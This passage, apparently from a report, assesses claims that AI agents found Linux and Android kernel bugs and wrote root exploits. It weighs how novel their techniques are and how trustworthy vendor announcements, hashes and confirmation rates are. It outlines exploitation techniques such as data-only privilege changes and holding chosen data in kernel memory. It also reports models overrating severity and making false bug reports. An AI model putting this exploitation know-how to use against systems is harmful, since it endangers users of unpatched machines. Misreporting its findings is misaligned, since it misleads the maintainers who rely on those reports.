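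Comparing very different methods, such as syzbot's fuzzing and a model's reading of source code, would be more reliable, because a bug that is easy for one to find may be hard for the other. If OpenAI published its list, researchers could count how many of its 948 entries match crashes that syzbot found independently over the same period. They would have to compare only code that both searched and bugs that both could detect, since syzbot reports many crashes that are no use to an attacker.

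## Can an exploit be new when the bug is old?

An exploit can be new even if the bug is well known. Suppose a bug has been public for a year, and a model writes a program that uses it to gain root access. The program might contain an idea that no specialist has seen, or it might be a published exploit with a few numbers changed.

### Four levels of novelty

Kernel exploits are usually built from primitives. A primitive is a limited power over the kernel, such as the ability to read protected memory or change one value. An exploit starts with the primitive the bug provides and uses it to get stronger ones until it gains root access.

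An exploit's overall strategy is its route from the bug to root access. It may change the kernel's record of who the attacker is or, as Copy Fail did, alter the cached copy of a trusted file. Specialists know only a modest number of these routes, so a new one is rare and fairly easy to recognise.

An exploitation technique is a reusable method for one step of an exploit. Checking whether a technique is new takes much more work, because people describe them in research papers, conference talks, company blogs and bounty write-ups. Sometimes the only record is the code of an old exploit whose author never explained that step.

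An exploit may also combine known techniques in a new way. This happens often because there are so many combinations. If an exploit has four steps and specialists know ten techniques for each, there are 10,000 ways to build it. The judge therefore has to ask both whether anybody has published the combination and whether a specialist would have found it obvious.

Finally, someone may adapt an existing exploit to another kernel or device. The judge then needs the original exploit to see how much of it changed.

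| Level | What would be new about a Plum exploit | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strategy | A route to root that nobody has used before | Surveys of the field and well-known past exploits |
| Technique | A method for one step that would also work on other bugs | Papers, talks, write-ups and exploit code for the same kind of step |
| Combination | Known techniques joined in an untried way | Exploits for similar bugs, and what a specialist would try first |
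| Adaptation | Changes that make a published exploit work elsewhere | The original exploit |

Researchers use the word "strategy" differently. *PRIMSYNTH* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-days, in using it to mean the bug-specific method that produces the first useful primitive. Shehada and Qian, who built the Android exploits described in *Aftershock*, use it to mean the whole path to root. Readers therefore cannot compare counts of "new strategies" or "new techniques" from different sources without knowing what each source counted.

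### Can an unpublished technique already be known?

Specialists have good reasons to keep techniques secret. A bounty hunter can reuse a secret method on the next bug, whereas publishing it helps rivals and may prompt kernel developers to block it. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a collection of public and private techniques to help it exploit a kernel bug, which is direct evidence that such secrets exist.

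A literature search can therefore prove that a technique is old, but not that it is new. Asking experienced exploit writers is a useful further check, but no expert knows every technique that others keep secret, and one who recognises such a technique has a reason not to mention it.

If we want to know whether a model can come up with its own techniques, it's enough that nobody had published the technique, because the model could not have read about it in training. A few specialists may have known it for years, but that doesn't weaken the evidence unless someone gave the model their private notes. Private knowledge does matter a great deal when we ask whether the model has made attackers more dangerous, since some attackers may already be using the technique.

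### OpenAI's ten techniques

The search that gave OpenAI its 948 root exploits also led to its largest claim about technique. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that, to the best of its knowledge, the agents had "discovered and used at least 10 novel Linux exploitation techniques". The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) lists them by kind:

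- two kinds of kernel object that an attacker can use to fill memory with chosen data and keep it there;
- two ways of arranging memory pages so that an exploit works more reliably;
- five "data-only" methods, which gain privileges by changing the kernel's data rather than by making it run the attacker's code;
- one method that makes the kernel treat one type of object as another.

The Slashdot article *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) names the model as GPT-6 Cyber. Many of the bugs may also have been new, but a technique can be new even if the bug is old.

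All ten seem to be new as techniques, though some may be small steps. Attackers have long filled kernel memory with chosen data, so the first two items are new ingredients for an old method. The five data-only methods could be five separate ideas or five versions of one. If versions of the same idea were counted once, the total might be well below ten.

Readers can't check any of this because, as Shehada and Qian point out, OpenAI has released no technical details. Secrecy is easier to justify for an exploit technique than for an ordinary bug. Describing a bug does users little harm once they have installed the fix. But a technique still works on other bugs after developers fix the one a model first used it on, and blocking it may require changing the kernel's defences.

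The eventual bug fixes also won't settle whether an exploit is new, because a fix usually shows little about how an agent got from the faulty code to root access.

OpenAI's own human review doesn't establish that a technique is new, because a reviewer can examine an exploit and its patch properly without knowing whether another exploit writer has used the same trick. The phrase "to the best of our knowledge" is an acknowledgement of this limit, but some coverage left it out. Axios, as quoted by Slashdot, described the techniques as "previously unknown, according to OpenAI".

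To judge how inventive the agents were, readers would need to know who decided that the techniques were new, what those people compared the techniques with, and how many exploits they examined. If they examined all 948 and each new technique appeared once, about 1% of the exploits contained one. If they examined a sample of 200, about 5% of the sample did. How they chose the sample would matter too, because a sample of the most unusual exploits would contain more new techniques than a random one.

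OpenAI could provide better evidence without publishing the techniques. For example, it could show them in confidence to several experienced kernelCTF participants and publish the participants' names and their verdict on each technique. It could also publish checksums now, in case somebody else publishes the techniques first, and publish the details once defences are in place.

### What was new in Aftershock's exploits?

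Shehada and Qian published an analysis of the verified exploits that their agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had built for 17 known kernel bugs on Android. They went through the code of every exploit, identified the mechanisms that made it work, and compared these with the mechanisms in earlier exploits.

Their summary lists 20 mechanisms: 6 overall strategies, 9 techniques and 5 measures to improve reliability. For 17 of the 20, they cite earlier work that used the same mechanism. The sources include academic papers, Project Zero articles, company reports and kernelCTF entries, among them Quang Le's account of the race that had been in the kernel since 2005. Several date from 2026, so a judge who checked only the literature through 2025 would have counted some known methods as new.

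The agent mostly used established methods. Seven exploits edited the attacker's privileges directly, and six replaced the record that holds them. Sixteen of the 17 exploits controlled which processor their code ran on, which makes the layout of memory more predictable. Shehada and Qian, who gave the agent no advice on exploitation, suggest that these methods reflect what the model learned in training.

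They call two strategies and three techniques novel. In outline, these are:

- turning off Android's access restrictions first, then using the debugging tools this unlocks to find the data the exploit needs to change;
- redirecting one of the kernel's permission checks to another genuine kernel function that gives the answer the attacker wants, which satisfies a defence against jumps to arbitrary code;
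- using an unfinished network connection to keep a block of chosen data in kernel memory;
- using contention for a file lock for the same purpose;
- telling from a brief slowdown that the exploit has won a race, because the kernel takes extra time to write a warning.

The first is the most interesting. Exploits normally locate their target before doing any damage, but here the agent did the damage first. Five of the 17 exploits did this, all from separate runs, so the model seems to reach the idea fairly readily, perhaps because Android's restrictions leave few alternatives. Human specialists facing the same restrictions could well have thought of it too and never written it down.

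Shehada and Qian describe each of the other four in only one exploit, and the redirected check and the network method share the same one, so the four span three exploits. Depending on how many of those three are among the five, between 5 and 8 of the 17 exploits contained something novel.

Both new strategies build on published work. They depend on knowing where the kernel sits in memory, which address randomisation is supposed to hide. A 2025 Project Zero article had already shown how to get around that defence on the Pixel phones, and the agent contributed the steps that came after.

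Some of the novelty also depends on how finely one divides the methods. Shehada and Qian list deliberate lock contention among the established techniques, citing Le, but count one use of a file lock as new. They name the closest earlier method they know of, a 2023 technique that also uses the file system to stall the kernel, but in a different way. A strict judge might call the agent's version a variation, and readers can look up both methods to decide for themselves.

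Readers can also compare the agent's methods with published exploits, which already existed for two of the three bugs on which it used the last four methods. If those exploits work differently, the agent probably did not remember its methods from them. Shehada and Qian report whether the agent succeeded on the bugs with published exploits, but not how its methods differed from the published ones.

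A new technique may not be a good one. The exploit that detects a slowdown worked in only one of ten trials, while the one with the redirected check worked in all ten. The agents also could not learn from each other. According to the researchers, the network method would have been a cleaner replacement for the file lock, but the agent that needed it was working on a different bug and never found it.

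The network method also resembles the first item on OpenAI's list, since both involve an object that keeps chosen data in memory for as long as the attacker wants. Both pipelines ran OpenAI models, so they may have found the same technique. Until OpenAI releases the details, nobody outside the company can tell whether the two lists overlap.

### How new is an adapted exploit?

Adapting an exploit can mean almost anything from copying it to redesigning it. Shehada and Qian's agent moved its exploits to newer and neighbouring kernels. The exploit for Dirty Frag, a relative of Copy Fail, needed no changes to its attack code and cost less than $2 to move each time. Several others needed only new values for the positions of data in memory.

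At the other extreme, moving one exploit to a neighbouring branch cost $838. The older kernel lacked a part of the scheduler (the code that decides which program runs next) that the exploit depended on, so the agent had to redesign two of the exploit's main components. Another move, which cost $292, required a new object made from parts of three kernel features. Although these are called adaptations, they have a better claim to be new exploits than some programs that people write from scratch.

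Cost is only a rough guide to how much the agent had to invent. For one bug, both adaptations happened to target the same kernel, but one cost $11.59 and the other $32.51. The difference came entirely from how the agent went about the work.

### A case where an agent needed an expert

Bajaj and colleagues used a much less independent agent. With Claude Opus 4.6 and a fuzzer, they found a race in the kernel code that makes several network connections work as one. The bug was more than four years old and could make the kernel free the same block of memory twice. Their exploit for it won $10,000 from kernelCTF.

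The kernel checks for double frees and stops the program responsible, so the exploit had no time to put anything useful in the freed memory. The agent spent two days trying to get around this and failed. A human expert then saw that an unrelated part of the network code could delay the second free. With that delay in place, the agent completed the remaining steps.

The expert's choice was a new combination rather than a new technique, at least as Bajaj and colleagues describe it. The expert had to know both parts of the kernel and see that one would solve a problem in the other.

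The agent also had trouble choosing among known techniques. It tried to replace the freed block with two well-known kinds of object, but current kernels don't allocate either kind from that block's pool. The agent learned this only from errors, whereas a trained expert would have ruled out both at the start. It made progress after the researchers explained how the memory was organised and named a suitable object. A model may therefore know many public techniques without knowing when they apply.

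Bajaj and colleagues conclude that human expertise is still necessary at critical steps for complex bugs on a well-defended Linux kernel. Their evidence is one exploit, and their research was mainly about finding bugs. They did not run the agent several times without help, so it might have found the delay on another attempt. This case is also a poor test of what a model can invent, because if the finished exploit had contained an unpublished technique, it might have come from their collection of private techniques.

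### Building exploits from known parts

PRIMSYNTH, built by Wang, Chen and colleagues, is designed to assemble exploits from known parts. Given a CVE number, one of its agents searches vulnerability databases, patches and the web, including for any public proof of concept. Other agents work out which primitives the bug provides, test them on a virtual machine, and join them into a chain. If the test results match a pattern in its library, PRIMSYNTH fills in a template. Otherwise, a language model looks for another path.

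The researchers tested it on 16 known Linux bugs from 2019 to 2026. They report that it produced 82.4% of the steps when a public proof of concept was available and 61.3% when none was, in an average of 72 seconds. These are success rates for individual steps, not for working root exploits.

Twelve of the 16 bugs had a public proof of concept. The gap between the two groups' rates does not measure how much a proof of concept helps, because the other four bugs could have been harder or easier for other reasons. A better test would have been to run PRIMSYNTH again on some of the twelve with the proof of concept withheld.

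PRIMSYNTH's scores also provide little evidence about novelty, because the researchers checked the primitives it found against known answers and counted agreement with earlier work as success. Six of the 16 chains end at the same kernel setting, which suggests that PRIMSYNTH reuses a few standard endings.

Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that it can find paths beyond those in public exploits, but neither of their two examples is convincing evidence of a new exploit. They say both bugs lack a public proof of concept, but their list of test bugs records a public proof of concept for one of them. For the other, the text describes a chain linking two kernel objects, while the results show only one step and one object.

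### Mythos Preview and old kernel bugs

It is harder to tell whether Mythos Preview's exploits are new. Anthropic reports that the model wrote root exploits for Linux without human help, using "subtle race conditions" and ways around address randomisation. This is evidence that it can carry out some of the steps at which other agents failed, but even a difficult exploit can consist entirely of standard techniques.

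u1f383 had already explained how to exploit the ipset bug, so Mythos Preview's program could not be the first exploit for it, but it might still contain a new technique or combination of techniques. A step-by-step comparison of the two exploits can show whether it does. If they use the same objects in the same order, recall is a strong possibility. If they reach root by different routes, the model probably worked out much of its exploit itself, although each technique could still come from its training data.

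An old exploit technique can need a new arrangement. Mythos Preview attacked the file server of FreeBSD, another operating system, with a chain of 20 short fragments of code already on the machine, and split the chain across several network packets. Exploit writers have used such chains for about two decades, so the interest is in how the model made this one work. FreeBSD is also an easier target than a well-defended Linux system because, as Bajaj and colleagues point out, it ships with address randomisation switched off.

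### Do the differences come from models, dates or tasks?

| Work | Model | Help with exploitation | What it reports as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October run | GPT-6 Cyber | Not public | At least 10 techniques, details withheld |
| *Aftershock* | GPT-5.6 Sol | None beyond the public fix | 2 strategies and 3 techniques |
| *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Private techniques and an expert | No new technique claimed |

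The model probably explains much of the difference. On the ExploitGym benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 30% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 fewer than 2%. An agent running Opus 4.6 would probably get stuck on a hard kernel bug, and one running GPT-5.6 Sol would do so less often.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* appeared in October 2026, shortly before OpenAI's announcement, but it describes a bug that developers fixed in March, so its conclusion about the need for human experts applies to a model from early 2026. *Aftershock* shows that a later model could sometimes replace an unsuitable kernel object without advice, for example when it moved exploits between branches.

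The tasks also differed. Bajaj and colleagues describe one bug in detail, including the two days of failure, whereas Shehada and Qian looked for new methods only in the 17 exploits that worked. Shehada and Qian's agent also failed on three bugs that other people had already exploited. On two of them, much as Bajaj and colleagues saw, it made partial progress but could not control the timing or the contents of memory well enough. Shehada and Qian suspect the agent did not know some of the relevant techniques, and think expert advice would have helped.

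Android may also have made new techniques more likely. It blocks ordinary apps from using many of the features that Linux exploits usually rely on, so an agent that knows the standard methods has to find substitutes. On an ordinary Linux server, the same agent might have succeeded more often and invented less, because the published methods would have worked.

A direct test would give GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.6 the same old bugs, the same budget and no expert help, on both Android and ordinary Linux. Specialists would judge the exploits without knowing which model wrote them. The network bug from *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* would suit models whose training ended before October 2026, because the expert's solution was not in the public fix. A model that thought of the delay by itself would have supplied the step for which Opus 4.6 needed a human.

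## How far can a published claim be trusted?

Most claims that a model found a kernel bug come from the company that built the model or from one that sells a tool based on it. Outsiders can check some of these claims against kernel fixes and mailing lists, but have to take others on trust.

### Which evidence is strongest?

This table ranks five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, by how well they show that a bug is real.

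| Evidence | Is the bug real? | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | Weak evidence, since models produce many false reports | No evidence |
| A crash on a running kernel | Good evidence if a detector reports an illegal access in the expected code | No evidence |
| An exploit run on a clean machine | Very good evidence, and shows that the bug is dangerous | Shows only that the machine lacked a fix |
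| A maintainer's fix | Very good evidence, because the finder does not control it | Shows that the fixed branch had no earlier fix |
| Repetition by outsiders | The best evidence | No evidence, since a model may have read about the bug by then |

The middle of the order is debatable, because a maintainer's fix is more independent than an exploit the finder ran, but the exploit is better evidence that an attacker could use the bug. None of the five can replace a search of the public record for earlier traces of the bug.

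A crash is convincing evidence of a memory error because a detector, rather than the model, checks whether an illegal access occurred. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and that all 112 were real.

Evidence for a claim can build up, as it did for a use-after-free bug that Nicholas Carlini reported in futex, a Linux feature that lets one task wait for another. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-1BCAFJCC · torvalds/linux* reproduces his 23 March 2026 report to the maintainers. He wrote that a language model had found the bug and that he had validated it himself. The kernel's memory-error detector did not flag the bug, but an extra diagnostic message showed it, and an exploit gained root on a pre-release version of Ubuntu. Carlini had relied on the model even more for the exploit, and had confirmed only that it worked.

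Three days later, the maintainer Peter Zijlstra merged a fix. Zijlstra (2026) wrote in *futex* that "Nicholas reported that his LLM found" the flaw. The fix is independent evidence that the bug was real, but Zijlstra was only repeating what Carlini had told him about the model. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the exploit because Anthropic's public record does not include the program.

Finders can also mislabel their own evidence. The summary in Anthropic's record of the ksmbd overflow, *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV · torvalds/linux*, describes the bug as "not yet dynamically reproduced", but the report sent to the kernel's security team included a proof of concept.

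### What do announcements leave out?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities but described very few, because more than 99% were still unpatched. Readers could not check whether the vulnerabilities it did not describe were real, let alone new.

Announcements also tend to leave out failures, so readers cannot tell a model that usually succeeds from one that succeeded once in a thousand attempts. Carlini and colleagues, who were more open than most, gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 as potentially exploitable, and they report that more than half of its attempts on those 40 succeeded. They also report that several thousand scans of the kernel found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but that the model could not exploit any of them remotely.

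A count of the flaws a model found also leaves out the ones it missed. Notebookcheck's *Bad Epoll* describes a Linux flaw that gives any local user root access. Mythos had reviewed the same section of code and found a related flaw but missed this one, which a human researcher, Jaeyoung Chung, found.

False-alarm rates are rarer still. Anthropic (2026) publishes one on a dashboard for its programme to find and report flaws in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The other candidates may be less reliable, because Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. The 94% also includes real bugs that somebody else had already reported, so it does not show how many were new. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this outside check. These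 figures cover 680 projects, of which the Linux kernel is only one.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) questions the confirmation rate, then 91.4%. He points out that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings and listed only 202 as fixed. He also cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl. Of the five findings Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

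Five findings are too few to estimate a rate, and a withdrawn finding is not necessarily false, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to its details creates a replacement, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). But the dashboard's count of reported bugs had been too high, and Anthropic lowered it in November after discovering that many of the bugs were duplicates of its own findings.

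Severity ratings need similar care when the finder assigns them. The outside firms gave the same rating as Claude for 88% of 1,868 findings. When they disagreed, Claude's rating was higher three times as often as it was lower. They agreed with only 170 (56%) of the 302 ratings of "critical". Maintainers disagreed more. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude classed 91.5% as critical or high and maintainers only 51.3%.

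Maintainers usually know best how people use their software, but the finder sometimes knows more about a particular bug. In its record, Anthropic rates the futex bug "high", whereas Red Hat (2026) gave it a draft rating of "Moderate" in an April entry, assuming it could only crash the machine. Anthropic's higher rating was probably the better one, but it did not publish the report describing the root exploit until August.

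Almost everyone who publishes these figures has a commercial interest. Anthropic gains if customers think its models are unusually capable, and it hires the firms that check its findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Such an interest gives a company a reason to publish its best example and leave out the failed runs, even if the numbers it publishes are correct. A claim is more convincing when it includes results that don't help its author, such as Mythos Preview's failed attempts to write remote exploits.

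### Can a company prove a claim without revealing the bug?

Companies have a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched bug, because attackers could use them. Anthropic describes the software industry's convention as disclosure after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so that users have time to update. Even that may be too soon for some devices. The Pixel phones in *Aftershock* often waited about six months for a fix.

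But this argument applies only to details that would help an attacker. A company can reveal how many runs failed, what share of reports were wrong, which model it used and when that model's training ended without endangering anyone.

A cryptographic hash, the kind of checksum that kernelCTF participants submit, is a partial remedy for unpublished details. The finder publishes the hash now and the report later, and anyone can then check whether the two match. Changing even one character of the report would produce a different hash, so a match proves that the finder had this document when the hash appeared.

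In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published five hashes of unreleased documents about Linux kernel flaws. Four covered reports and programs for local privilege escalation, and one covered a flaw that reveals a kernel address. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A July copy of their post still showed only the hashes, but the deadline for a flaw reported in late March was not until early August.

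Anthropic also set up a larger public ledger of hashes. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told a security mailing list about it on 23 May, the day after it appeared. By November it had 7,349 entries. Each entry begins as a bare hash. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has told the maintainers, then the project's name and the report once the disclosure period is over. Its rules forbid removing a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. Without this rule, a company could publish hashes of a thousand guesses, reveal the ten that proved right and delete the others.

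The ledger now lists two Linux flaws with CVE numbers, the futex bug and one in epoll, which programs use to watch many files or connections at once. The futex bug is one of the bugs the April announcement was based on. Carlini and colleagues linked to a copy of its fix in their post, and Tenable's *CVE-2026-31554* lists the same commit. Anthropic published the full report on 17 August, 147 days after sending it to the maintainers and 12 days past the limit promised in April.

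The hash for this bug does not prove the ledger's date of 24 March. The hashed document contains a creation date of 14 May, so Anthropic cannot have computed the hash in March, and the document cannot be the file behind any of the April hashes either. Anthropic acknowledges that the ledger's dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the hashes. The dates for this bug are also inconsistent, since the document gives the time of discovery as 24 March, the day after Carlini reported the bug.

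Zijlstra's fix is better evidence of the date because it appeared publicly on 26 March and Anthropic did not control it. A hash is useful only if outsiders can confirm when it was first public. For most entries in the ledger, a dated copy of the page would be better evidence than the date printed beside the hash.

Dates matter because other people may fix a bug while a company waits to report it. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* mentions a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity later counted 18 findings that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's models may have found some of these bugs first, and a hash published before the patch could help show that.

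### Can small models find the same bugs?

The best-known challenge to Anthropic's announcement came from AISLE, whose founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in April 2026 that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE's business is a bug-finding system that can use many companies' models, so it benefits from this conclusion as much as Anthropic benefits from the opposite one. All of AISLE's examples come from software other than Linux.

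All eight models that AISLE tested on FreeBSD's file-server bug recognised it, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time. Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE gave the models the faulty function, told them it handled data from the network, and asked them to look for security problems.

After a reader pointed out that a model that called every function faulty would have done just as well on the earlier test, AISLE ran six models three times each on both the faulty function and the repaired one. The models reported a bug in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code. Only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

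False alarms matter much more in a search of a whole codebase. Suppose a kernel has 10,000 functions, 10 of them faulty. A model that finds every bug but wrongly flags two-thirds of the sound functions would produce 10 correct reports and about 6,660 wrong ones. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would produce about 100 wrong reports, or ten for each real bug. The rate on ordinary functions is probably below two-thirds, since they look less like faulty code than repaired functions do. Even so, a model that is very good at recognising a flaw in a supplied function can be almost useless for finding one in a whole kernel.

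AISLE then built a simple scanner to test how well models search for bugs. A model describes each file, looks for bugs in it and reviews its own findings several times, using text searches of the rest of the code. Fort's *System Over Model* reports that six models given the whole 1,653-line file found the FreeBSD bug in 13 of 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. The repeated reviews may have removed many false alarms, but the test did not count false reports of other bugs.

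Fort argues that the scanner would find the bug just as well in a search of the whole kernel, because it examines each file separately. That is true of the scanning itself, but somebody would still have to notice the correct report among all the others, and Fort does not say how highly the scanner would have ranked it.

The strongest evidence comes from a scan of FreeBSD's entire kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings and reported several to FreeBSD's developers, who confirmed at least one. All the computing for this work, including tests on other systems, cost under $100. A small model can therefore find a real bug in a whole kernel when people check its highest-ranked findings, but Fort does not state how many of those findings were wrong.

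Tests that researchers ran after a bug was public have another weakness, because the researchers already knew the answer. They chose the function or file, and could have adjusted their instructions until the models found the bug. Fort says that for a test on OpenSSL, AISLE picked the bug that its scanner detected most reliably, and that he expects the scanner to miss many of the company's other finds. Recall is less of a worry, at least for GPT-OSS-120b and its smaller version, because OpenAI released them in August 2025, months before anyone published the FreeBSD bug. A model trained later could have read Anthropic's account or AISLE's own.

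One of the new bugs AISLE found avoids much of this problem. It is a memory error in FreeBSD's network code that had apparently been there for 26 years. AISLE reported it in confidence, published a hash of its analysis, and gave the file containing the bug to six models, which found it in 17 of 19 runs. If AISLE is right that nobody had reported the bug before, the models could not have read about it. But AISLE chose the file, so this was a test of recognition for every model except GPT-5.4-nano, which had found the bug in the original scan.

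The confirmed bug is less clearly new. Fort describes it as a "missing 2017 Coverity fix" (Coverity is a program that checks code for errors), which suggests that developers had repaired the same mistake elsewhere years before. If so, the model found that FreeBSD lacked an existing fix, and the repaired code may have been in its training data.

AISLE's results show that at least some of Anthropic's most prominent examples could be spotted without its best model, but not that small models could have done the rest of the work. None of the models produced Mythos Preview's method of fitting a long attack into several small messages, and AISLE did not test whether the alternatives they proposed worked. For Linux, the closest comparison is Manizada's pair of ksmbd overflows, which a fairly small model found in a part of the kernel that a person had chosen.

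### What do the maintainers' figures show?

Kernel maintainers are useful sources because they have to deal with false reports and aren't selling a model. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle reports to the kernel's security team, has said that they rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, a more than tenfold increase. He also found that most of the recent reports were correct, which was not true of the earlier wave of AI-generated reports.

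This is good evidence that models now help people find many real bugs, but it doesn't show how many of those bugs are new. Many correct reports are duplicates, and others may describe a flaw that syzbot listed a year ago or that mainline has already fixed. A correct report may also describe an ordinary bug that is of no use to an attacker.

The number of CVEs fixed per kernel release grew roughly fourfold in 2026. This figure has a similar limitation, because a kernel CVE mainly records a fix. If developers used a model to clear a backlog of old syzbot crashes, the count would rise even though every bug was already known.

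More reports probably caused some of the growth in CVEs, but the two figures can't be combined to estimate how many bugs models discovered, because kernel CVEs also cover fixes for bugs that nobody reported as security problems, and many records don't include whether a model was involved.

### Questions to ask about a claim

Suppose a company called Fernhill announces that its model "autonomously discovered 40 critical zero-days in the Linux kernel", one of them 19 years old. It publishes 40 hashes, links to six fixes and a video of one exploit. A reader could ask:

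1. What does the number count? Fernhill's technical notes describe 40 crashes with different titles. Several could come from one bug, so there may be fewer than 40 vulnerabilities.
2. Who else has confirmed them? Maintainers have fixed six, so those are almost certainly real. The video adds little, because nobody outside Fernhill has run the exploit.
3. What is the earliest public trace of each bug? For two of the six, a search turns up syzbot crash reports from the previous year. Those two were not zero-days. The 19-year-old bug has no earlier trace, but its age alone would not have shown that.
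4. What could the model have read, and what did people tell it? Fernhill names the model and its training cutoff, but does not say whether it had web access. It might have looked up the two syzbot reports. "Autonomously" is also hard to judge without the prompts.
5. How many runs failed, and how many reports were wrong? Fernhill gives neither number. Forty real bugs among 50 reports would mean a reliable tool, and 40 among 4,000 would mean that people did most of the sorting.
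6. Who decided that the bugs were critical? The model did. Red Hat rates three of the six fixed bugs as moderate, and has not rated the others.
7. What will outsiders be able to check later? The hashes will be useful if Fernhill sets a date for publishing the reports and someone independent has saved a copy of the page.

A reader can be confident from this evidence that Fernhill reported six real bugs and that four of them were probably new to the public. Fernhill would need to publish more before a reader could tell how much of the work the model did and whether the other 34 bugs are real.
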